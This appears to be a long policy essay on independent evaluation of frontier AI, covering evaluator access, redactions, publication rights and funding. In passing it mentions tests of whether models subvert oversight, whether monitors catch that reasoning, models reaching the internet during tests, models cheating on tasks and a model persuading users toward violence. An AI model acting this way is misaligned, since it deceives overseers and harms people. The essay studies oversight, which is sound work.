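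If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't do most of what it set out to do. Records from one part of training could show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether another part did, or how models behaved later when employees used them for real work. Apollo could still test whether it could provoke subversion in whatever models it had. To judge whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind an attempt, it would need to examine those monitors and a wide range of transcripts. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

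Chen's word "initial" allows a less serious explanation. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages, so it may have meant to start with one part of training and add more later. But four months is short, and access that starts in the third month is much less useful than access from the first day. The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway, presumably because it expected to learn something useful and to get more access later. It had secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, Apollo might have had to choose between leaving and publishing a report that looked more thorough than it was.

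The episode shows how much a voluntary assessment depends on publicity. Apollo can't compel OpenAI to give it access, but it can embarrass the company by saying publicly what it wasn't allowed to see. This tactic works best while politicians and customers are paying attention, and fewer developers may be willing to work with an evaluator that uses it often.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. The model's weights are their most valuable asset. A thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere, remove its safeguards and sell it, and the developer could never get it back. A helpful-only model needs protection even if nobody can copy its weights, because anyone who gets into the evaluator's account can ask it for instructions the ordinary model refuses to give.

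The evaluator's own computers are another weak point. In 2026, models reached the public internet during tests run by outsiders. A developer that sends an evaluator an unreleased model relies on the evaluator's sandbox, and an organisation with a few dozen researchers may find it hard to build one that contains a very capable agent. OpenAI says that sensitive access requires strict security measures, which it updates as models become more capable. This requirement is legitimate, but it will also tend to favour evaluators with enough money to meet it.

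Trade secrets create a different risk, because the same evaluator may work for competing developers. METR, for example, has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who learns how one company trained its model could unintentionally reveal details to another. Competitors could also use leaked reasoning traces to train their own models. Embedded staff are particularly likely to come across trade secrets by accident, for example on a whiteboard or in a conversation at lunch.

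Developers may also worry about what evaluators will find. An embedded assessor might uncover misconduct that leads to a lawsuit, and a court could order the assessor to hand over its notes. Companies are entitled to plan for this, but the public has little reason to sympathise if a company restricts access mainly to avoid being found out. Outsiders will often struggle to tell this motive from a real security concern.

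Having evaluators work on site solves several of the security problems, because the weights and records stay on the developer's machines and staff can see who opens what. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off the premises. It also mentions cooling-off periods, which temporarily restrict what jobs people can take next. OpenAI included these in its protocols for the pilots.

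Most of these protections also give the developer some power over the assessment. A supervisor can see which transcripts the evaluators read and guess what they suspect. Limits on taking material away may prevent colleagues back at the evaluators' office from checking the analysis. To reduce the harm, a developer could have its security staff watch for copying without telling the team under assessment what the evaluators looked at, and could give another reviewer from the evaluators' organisation access to the secure room.

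Restrictions on evaluators should be proportionate to the risks they address. A ban on copying the weights protects the developer's most valuable asset and hardly hinders an evaluator who can run experiments on the developer's computers. A ban on unapproved conversations hinders the evaluator far more, and it adds less security if the evaluator has already passed vetting and signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI could reasonably relax the ban on conversations while keeping the ban on copying weights.

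## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

An evaluator who has read a developer's training records usually needs the developer's permission to tell anyone what they contain. The terms of that permission vary a lot, and readers can judge a report much better if they know which terms applied.

### From the first signature to the published report

An evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement before it sees anything confidential, and usually sends the developer a draft before it publishes. What the developer can do with the draft depends on the contract. If the developer has only a right of advance review, it can point out mistakes and secrets, but the evaluator decides what to change. A redaction right lets the developer remove passages. Some contracts also let the developer delay publication, for example while it fixes a fault. If the evaluator needs the developer's approval, the developer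 can stop the report, perhaps just by not answering.

An evaluator who needs the developer's approval to publish may also soften a criticism before sending the draft. Nobody outside would notice, because the developer wouldn't have removed anything.

Evaluators add rules of their own. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and tells staff not to base comments about AI companies on non-public information. A researcher may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at working autonomously. But outside official communications, the researcher should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability, because that could reveal something about unreleased models. METR also warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something can give information away.

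These rules make developers more willing to share information. They also prevent METR's researchers from hinting in an interview at something worrying they learned in confidence. The public can learn about it only from the official report, if the developer lets METR include it.

### The contract terms OpenAI published in 2025

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 gave it the right to approve what evaluators publish. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy check is useful, since outsiders can easily misunderstand an unfamiliar system. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so it would let OpenAI block an accurate report that contained no confidential information. It also sets no deadline for OpenAI to answer.

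A "non-public model" is any version that OpenAI hasn't released to the general public by the time the evaluator wants to publish. If an evaluator tests an early checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the final model, only the final model stops being non-public at launch. OpenAI will probably never release the version without safeguards, so its outputs stay confidential, although they may be the best evidence of what the model can do. Another clause treats everything the evaluator produces for OpenAI as confidential, whichever version it tested.

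A third excerpt is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain secret. It also exempts non-commercial research based on a publicly available version. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from more than one kind of agreement, and outsiders can't tell which evaluator signed which agreement.

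OpenAI does approve reports under such terms, and lists METR's and Irregular's work on GPT-5 and Apollo's on an earlier model, o1, as examples. These examples don't show how many reports OpenAI refused or changed, because a refused report leaves no public record. Still, few people outside the industry could have criticised these terms if OpenAI hadn't chosen to publish them.

### The terms of the 2026 pilots

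OpenAI gave the evaluators in its embedded pilots firmer rights. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. That category is broad, since embedded evaluators are there mainly to see non-public information. In return, Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard.

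Transluce is also not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, although it will examine at least one. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's alignment tests work well on released models but miss deception in a more capable internal one. Transluce could publish only the reassuring result about released models, perhaps with a warning that restrictions had affected its conclusions. The full findings would go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

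OpenAI has a reason for the ban, since competitors could learn about an unreleased model from its test results. But a narrower rule could also protect that information. For example, OpenAI could lift the ban once it releases the model, or let Transluce say whether the tests worked better or worse on internal models than on public ones.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a good rule, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce, because most unfavourable findings from internal records will contain something confidential that OpenAI can ask to redact.

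There is a case for requiring Apollo to get OpenAI's attestation, or independent evidence, before it publishes what employees say, because an engineer can be wrong about a system another team runs. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for giving evaluators statements about what they have learned informally. But to request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If only a few employees are approved to speak to Apollo, OpenAI may be able to work out who said it.

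If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, since readers who learn that the company wouldn't confirm a statement about its monitors, for instance, will want to know why.

Both companies' publication plans also have to allow for delay. Constantin reported in September that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish, and OpenAI included "responsible disclosure periods" in its protocols for the pilots. Security researchers similarly give software companies a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw. Delay makes sense for a working attack on a model's safeguards, because early publication would help attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company underestimated a risk, since it needs no secret repair and the public might want to know about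 it before the next launch.

METR received somewhat similar terms from Anthropic for an assessment of how fast the company's research is accelerating:

| Arrangement | What the developer can hold back | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | The whole publication | Nothing about the contract without permission |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Non-public information, by requesting redactions, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
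| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Confidential information, by requesting redactions, and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and refused attestations affected its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended significantly on it |

### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

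METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. If AI does more and more of this research, models could improve faster than anyone can check them.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor was given the chance. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected.

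For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR placed each model on a timeline. If Anthropic never released a model, METR could use the date when most employees got access. It then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

Since then, scores on the index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to construct the scale.

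METR's estimate depends heavily on those choices, ranging from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 under alternative assumptions. One such assumption concerns how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may arise because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

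Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. It is uncertain how progress on these tasks relates to less clearly defined work, and Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of its benchmarks.

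METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more.

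In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their work about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An experiment that takes an hour to write may wait a week for computing power and then fail. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

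### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods instead of more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said it was hard even to describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

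Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did this partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The effect on readers is much like that of a redaction. They know about the cancelled check because METR disclosed it. METR also disclosed that one of its evaluators had held job talks with Anthropic.

Anthropic was more open than OpenAI in one important respect, because it let METR publish benchmark results that included unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. The results for the internal models made this much harder to argue. METR couldn't have published those results under Transluce's terms with OpenAI.

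### What readers can infer from a disclosed redaction

A right to disclose redactions makes even unredacted reports more useful. Suppose developers remove important evidence from 30 of every 100 reports. Readers have to suspect all 100 if evaluators can't mention the removals. If evaluators always mention them, readers can trust that the other 70 reports are complete and read the 30 more cautiously. But evaluators can choose not to use the right. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

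Readers can also compare the conclusion with the published evidence. METR's published estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a sceptic who saw only those figures could reasonably believe that little had changed. METR had also seen the redacted evidence, and most of its team settled on about two. If they weighed that evidence competently and honestly, it can't have pointed strongly towards no acceleration.

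Mowshowitz goes further and thinks METR implied that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its final range, from 1.3 to 3, is also about as wide as the published confidence interval. The redacted evidence may have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real without narrowing its estimate of the size by much.

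Readers can't tell whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion, which matters most for claims about the future. By Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A specialist who expects progress to slow soon, for example because of a shortage of computing power for experiments, can't check whether METR properly considered that. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

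Many people will see only the headline figure. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the pace as "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, with no range and no mention of redactions. Evaluators should therefore put the most important limitation in the same sentence as the main result.

### Anthropic's reason and the objections to it

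Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had explained more broadly that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to examine the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

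This is a serious reason for the public as well as for Anthropic's shareholders. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing Anthropic's best methods would add to it. But the same redactions protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

They also can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. A competitor would learn much more from a description of a new training method than from a rounded estimate of how much faster methods are improving. Anthropic might reply that even a number can show a competitor which line of research is working. A good compromise would be to publish broad ranges where exact figures are sensitive, and to remove a finding only if a range would also reveal too much.

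Brinsa also objects to the timing, because once a model helps to build its successor, a delay in telling the public leaves less time for anyone to intervene. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. That seems reasonable for a first investigation of this kind, when the likely alternative was no report, but it is worse as a permanent arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings when it brought six METR employees into its offices.

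### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are allowed to tell them, and an employee who shares more than that can lose their job. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Wang, Balesni and Korbak, who had been METR's contact there, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

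On 9 October OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information, and it described a "significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026).

Both statements could be true, since someone whose job includes briefing evaluators can still send them a document without permission. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and what instructions they had. A company that wanted to punish employees for being too candid could make the same accusation as one that had a real leak.

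Developers could prevent many such disputes by writing down, before an assessment starts, who may share what. They could also name someone to quickly answer questions about unclear cases. The list of approved employees in Apollo's pilot partly sets out who may share what. It keeps evaluators from talking to some employees with useful information, but those on the list at least know that they may talk.

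### Remedies for redaction

The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions would limit redactions to narrow categories and a limited time. OpenAI's two-year term shows that a developer can accept an expiry date, but an evaluator that received information from OpenAI in December 2026 would have to keep it confidential until December 2028. By then, several newer models would probably have replaced the ones it concerned. The exception for trade secrets could also keep the most informative evidence hidden indefinitely. A better rule would end each redaction after six or twelve months unless the developer could persuade someone outside the company that publication would still do harm.

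Transluce's arrangement with the Safety and Security Committee means that people with authority at OpenAI could see the full report immediately, including findings the public can't see. This is valuable if the committee acts on those findings. But if it dismisses one about an internal model, Transluce can't publish that finding to let others judge.

A regulator would have less reason to protect the company and could compare reports from several developers. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. A confidentiality agreement need not prevent this, since one of the excerpts OpenAI published permits disclosures required by law or a court order, as long as the recipient tries to limit them and lets the other party take part in the proceedings. But subpoenas are slow for a fast-moving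 technology, and routine delivery to a regulator would work better, provided the regulator could keep the reports secure.

A developer could also show the redacted and unredacted versions of a report to a second reader, who would tell the public whether the redactions fitted the agreed grounds and whether the redacted version gave a fair impression. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a partial precedent. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could see what the public would not see.

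The second reader should examine what the developer omitted from a report as well as what it redacted, because a developer can avoid redactions by never including the sensitive evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic kept private, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey of model use. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

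When the redacted report is METR's own, someone outside METR has to read the full version and judge the redactions. Anthropic might resist this because it would share the confidential material with another organisation. But one or two people could do the review at Anthropic's offices in a few days, and they would need to publish only their opinion of the redactions.

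## Who pays for independent testing

An evaluator can have deep access and full publication rights and still hesitate to criticise the company that pays its staff. It has to get money from somewhere, because good researchers are expensive and tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power. Each source of money gives somebody the power to cut the evaluator off:

| Source | Who could withdraw it | Why they might |
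|---|---|---|
| Client fees | The company under test | An unwelcome finding, or a cheaper or gentler rival |
| Free computing | The developer or cloud company that supplies it | An unwelcome finding, or a shortage of capacity |
| Philanthropy | The donor, usually when a grant ends | New priorities, or doubts about the evaluator's work |
| Government grants and contracts | Ministers, officials or legislators | Budget cuts, or a change of policy |
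| Voluntary industry pool | The member companies | Cost, or a run of unwelcome findings across the industry |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature | Lobbying by the companies that pay it |

### Fees, gifts and public money

Client fees tie an evaluator's income most closely to the company it tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. Because the developer hires the auditor, it can switch to a more lenient one the next year.

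Free computing is less visible than a fee but can matter as much. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, because the donor can't take it back at will. They treat free credits from a developer or cloud company as only partly under the evaluator's control.

Philanthropy can pay for tests that developers have little reason to fund. In the first half of 2026, the charity Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, largely for tests of whether models manipulate people. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Google was the only major developer whose safety framework formally tracked models' ability to manipulate people, so the others had little reason to commission such tests. FAR.AI had earlier found that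 Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request made directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

Both grants supported work for the EU AI Office. The office was due to gain powers in August 2026 to enforce the AI Act against frontier developers, but it lacked the staff to run the tests itself. A private charity was therefore paying for evidence that a regulator needed. Such funding was useful in an emergency, but it gives donors a say in which risks the regulator can examine. If Founders Pledge had cared more about fraud than manipulation, the office might have had better tests for fraud.

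Government money avoids that problem but depends on politics. Founders Pledge thinks support for the UK AI Security Institute has weakened under the current government, and gave a think tank $100,000 to help defend the country's position on AI safety. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from Oxford, distinguishes between governments developing tests themselves, working with contractors, and giving grants to third parties. A contractor usually builds what the government asks for, while a grant can leave the evaluator freer to look for dangers the government hasn't thought of.

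### What system cards reveal about funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from 2026, is the best available account of how frontier testing is funded. It identifies the organisation behind every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each organisation's funders using what evaluators and funders had disclosed.

Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators worked with several developers, and in some cases developers funded the organisations that helped evaluate their models. Most of the remaining money came from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

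The researchers also tested whether this concentration could be a coincidence, and found that it was significantly greater than chance alone would produce. But nobody expects foundations to choose evaluators at random. Only a few foundations specialise in AI risk, and only a few organisations can test for it, so the money would probably be concentrated even if every funder chose purely on merit. The finding is better evidence of fragility than of bias. If two or three large funders changed their priorities in the same year, much of the field could run short of money.

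The map's gaps probably make developers' money look less important than it is. Some system cards don't name their outside assessors, and a confidential contract like OpenAI's may stop an evaluator from disclosing its fee. Foundations, by contrast, often publish their grants. The count also gives the same weight to a single benchmark run as to a month of expert testing, so the 68% figure doesn't show how much of the important evidence was internal.

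### METR and Epoch AI

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK AI Security Institute, and the Audacious Project, which pools large donations. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

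METR uses free tokens from developers. Losing one developer's tokens would disrupt METR's wider research as well as its tests of that developer's models. With $71 million, METR could probably buy enough tokens to keep testing public models. But developers don't sell access to unreleased models, so refusing fees removes only part of their influence.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, accepts fees from AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic, and several projects for OpenAI, including developing the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. When choosing clients, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors don't subsidise clients, and puts any profit into its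 public research.

Epoch AI still seems to depend more on donors than on any client. By the amounts it lists, Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That is about 96% of the total from donations with published amounts. Epoch AI doesn't publish what its clients paid, so outsiders can't work out how much it depends on any one of them. If it published each client's share of its income, they could do so without learning the price of any single project.

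METR's policy gives readers one less reason to doubt its favourable judgements of developers. But the policy works only for an organisation that can attract large donations, and donors can have stakes in AI companies too. Epoch AI's approach would suit more evaluators, provided they disclose as much as Epoch does.

OpenAI offers its outside assessors money or credits for its models because it wants the field to be well funded and sustainable. This is a good reason, since an assessor without rich donors can't afford weeks of unpaid work, and it seems fair for the company that creates a risk to pay for checking it. OpenAI also promises that no payment depends on the results. This rules out the crudest way of buying a good report, but it covers only the current job, so an assessor that is paid in full for an embarrassing report may still not get another contract.

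### A toy model of hiding a bad result

Suppose an evaluator finds something embarrassing and has to decide whether to report it. Let *p* be the chance that candour loses the client and *V* the value of that client's future business. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes the omission and *R* what the evaluator would then lose, including other clients who no longer trust it. If the evaluator cares only about money, hiding the result pays when

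*p* × *V* > *q* × *R*

The figures here are invented. If *p* is 0.3 and *V* is $2 million, candour costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. If *q* is 0.05 and *R* is $8 million, hiding the result costs $400,000 on average. So hiding it pays, even though exposure would cost four times as much as losing the client. Changing one figure at a time can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Average cost of candour | Average cost of hiding | Does hiding pay? |
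|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $600,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Nobody else sees the evidence (*q* = 0.01) | $600,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| A second tester often repeats the work (*q* = 0.2) | $600,000 | $1,600,000 | No |
| The client is worth less (*V* = $1 million) | $300,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Someone else assigns and pays evaluators (*p* = 0) | $0 | $400,000 | No |

With the original figures, honesty would be more profitable if the chance of exposure were above 7.5%. Redactions and confidential results make exposure less likely, so they are a concern even when they have a legitimate purpose. The calculation also suggests that frontier evaluators face more temptation than firms that test ordinary applications. A firm with fifty small clients can afford to lose one, but a frontier evaluator has only a handful of developers to work for.

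The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which surely stop many evaluators from hiding anything. It also includes only two choices, hiding a finding or reporting it in full. In practice an evaluator is more likely to soften a finding, for instance by calling a serious weakness "an area for improvement". Dishonesty is hard to prove in such cases, so the risk of exposure is tiny. Evaluators may therefore be much more tempted to soften results than to hide them.

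A good reputation can also be worth more to an evaluator than any one client. A developer that wants to reassure the public needs an evaluator people believe, and a scandal would destroy the evaluator's value to every customer. This increases *R*, but only if customers want credible tests. If they mainly want a certificate that is easy to get, an evaluator may do better with a reputation for leniency.

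### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could lose their licence for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

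Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept hiring its own auditors. For the other, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
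- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The researchers also arranged backchecks at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Auditors there had reported only 7% of readings for particulates, an air pollutant, as above the legal limit, but in the backchecks 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

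The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the central fund paid them. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered, since a firm's staff and equipment didn't change from one plant to the next.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. This estimate is less certain than the one for reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The new system hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits.

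Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped, but it wasn't randomised separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checked the readings, and backchecks alone might do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work.

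The most useful lesson for AI is that certification and a limit on consecutive years weren't enough while the client did the hiring. But the analogy is limited, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same instrument a few days later and expect a similar answer, while two good AI evaluators can disagree widely. Even METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely when it changed how it counted cheating. If evaluators' pay depended on agreement with a checker, they might all adopt the checker's method, and nobody would find what that method missed. It would be safer to pay a checker to re-run the evaluator's own tests and look for errors or missing results.

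Gujarat's regulator also had power over the factories, and in the year before the experiment it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of those in the study. Factories therefore had good reason to fear an honest audit, whereas a frontier developer can often carry on after a critical report. Better incentives for AI evaluators would make their reports more honest, but the effect on developers would depend on who could act on those reports.

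### Pooled funds and levies

The Gujarat system needed a central fund, and similar funds have been proposed for AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and then ignored signs of fraud.

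Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time would have been $10 million to $50 million per company. If five companies joined, the fund would have $50 million to $250 million, which could pay for several organisations of METR's size. The formula would need adjusting for developers that rent most of their computing power, because they may have little capital spending of their own.

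Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran at first, is a partial precedent. They also propose rotating assessors between companies, giving assessors a protected way to report interference, and punishing companies that retaliate.

In the toy model, a fund like this greatly reduces *p* compared with client fees, because an assessor can no longer lose its next job by annoying one developer. But developers could still leave the fund. If assessors started recommending that companies delay their models, every member would have a reason to pay less or to press for more lenient assessors. Koivula and Tlaie even want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members.

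A compulsory levy would deal with this better. Companies would have to pay regardless of what the assessors found, as banks in many countries pay for their own supervision. They could still lobby the legislature to cut the levy, but only in public and for the whole industry. Politicians might divert the money to other purposes, so the law should reserve it for testing and set the rate for several years at a time.

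Neither a pool nor a levy gives assessors access. A developer that couldn't choose or pay its assessor could still withhold an unreleased model or allow interviews with only two employees. A law that required payment but not access would leave the developer with much of its influence.

Assigning AI evaluators at random would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that only a few specialised private evaluators worked on AI, many of them focused on particular risks. If only two organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons, choosing between them at random changes little, and rotation would send the developer back to the same evaluator every other year. A fund should therefore spend some of its early money on training new evaluators, even if their first reports are worse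 than METR's would be. It could start random backchecks much sooner than random assignment, since one extra specialist can re-run part of another team's tests.

A modest version could begin without a new law. Developers could keep paying for tests but send the money through a non-profit that picks the assessor from a published list. Each contract would run for three years, and the developer couldn't cancel it. This would protect assessors for longer than a single job and show whether developers will accept assessors they didn't choose.

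### Who can't afford to evaluate

Most of these arrangements would help organisations that already have skilled staff, usually in rich countries. Many others lack the money, computers or authority to test models at all. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that every one relied on resources that would run out. IrokoBench, which tests models in African languages, combined computing credits from five short-term sources. Such a team may produce a good benchmark but be unable to run it on next year's models.

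The company under test can also provide the credits. Uhura, a safety benchmark in African languages, evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the help of free credits from OpenAI. Such credits are a convenience for METR, which has millions in donations, but a volunteer research community may be unable to run the test without them.

Good evaluation isn't always expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used only about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips for its speech-recognition study, paid for by a foundation grant. The South African SAfriSenti project used its institution's hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. Adan and colleagues rated these two as the most independent of the twelve, but acknowledge that this is partly because their definition of independence includes control over resources.

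Computing power isn't always the obstacle either. A study of AI that reads fetal ultrasounds ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and researchers in Barcelona designed the study and did the analysis. The hospitals could probably have afforded the card, but they didn't have the specialists or the authority to lead the work.

The same division appears among governments. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by the International Network, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and Kenya's tasks used a scoring system designed elsewhere. Canada also has no recorded model runs in the network's three joint exercises, so national income can't fully explain the division. Either country may have preferred its role.

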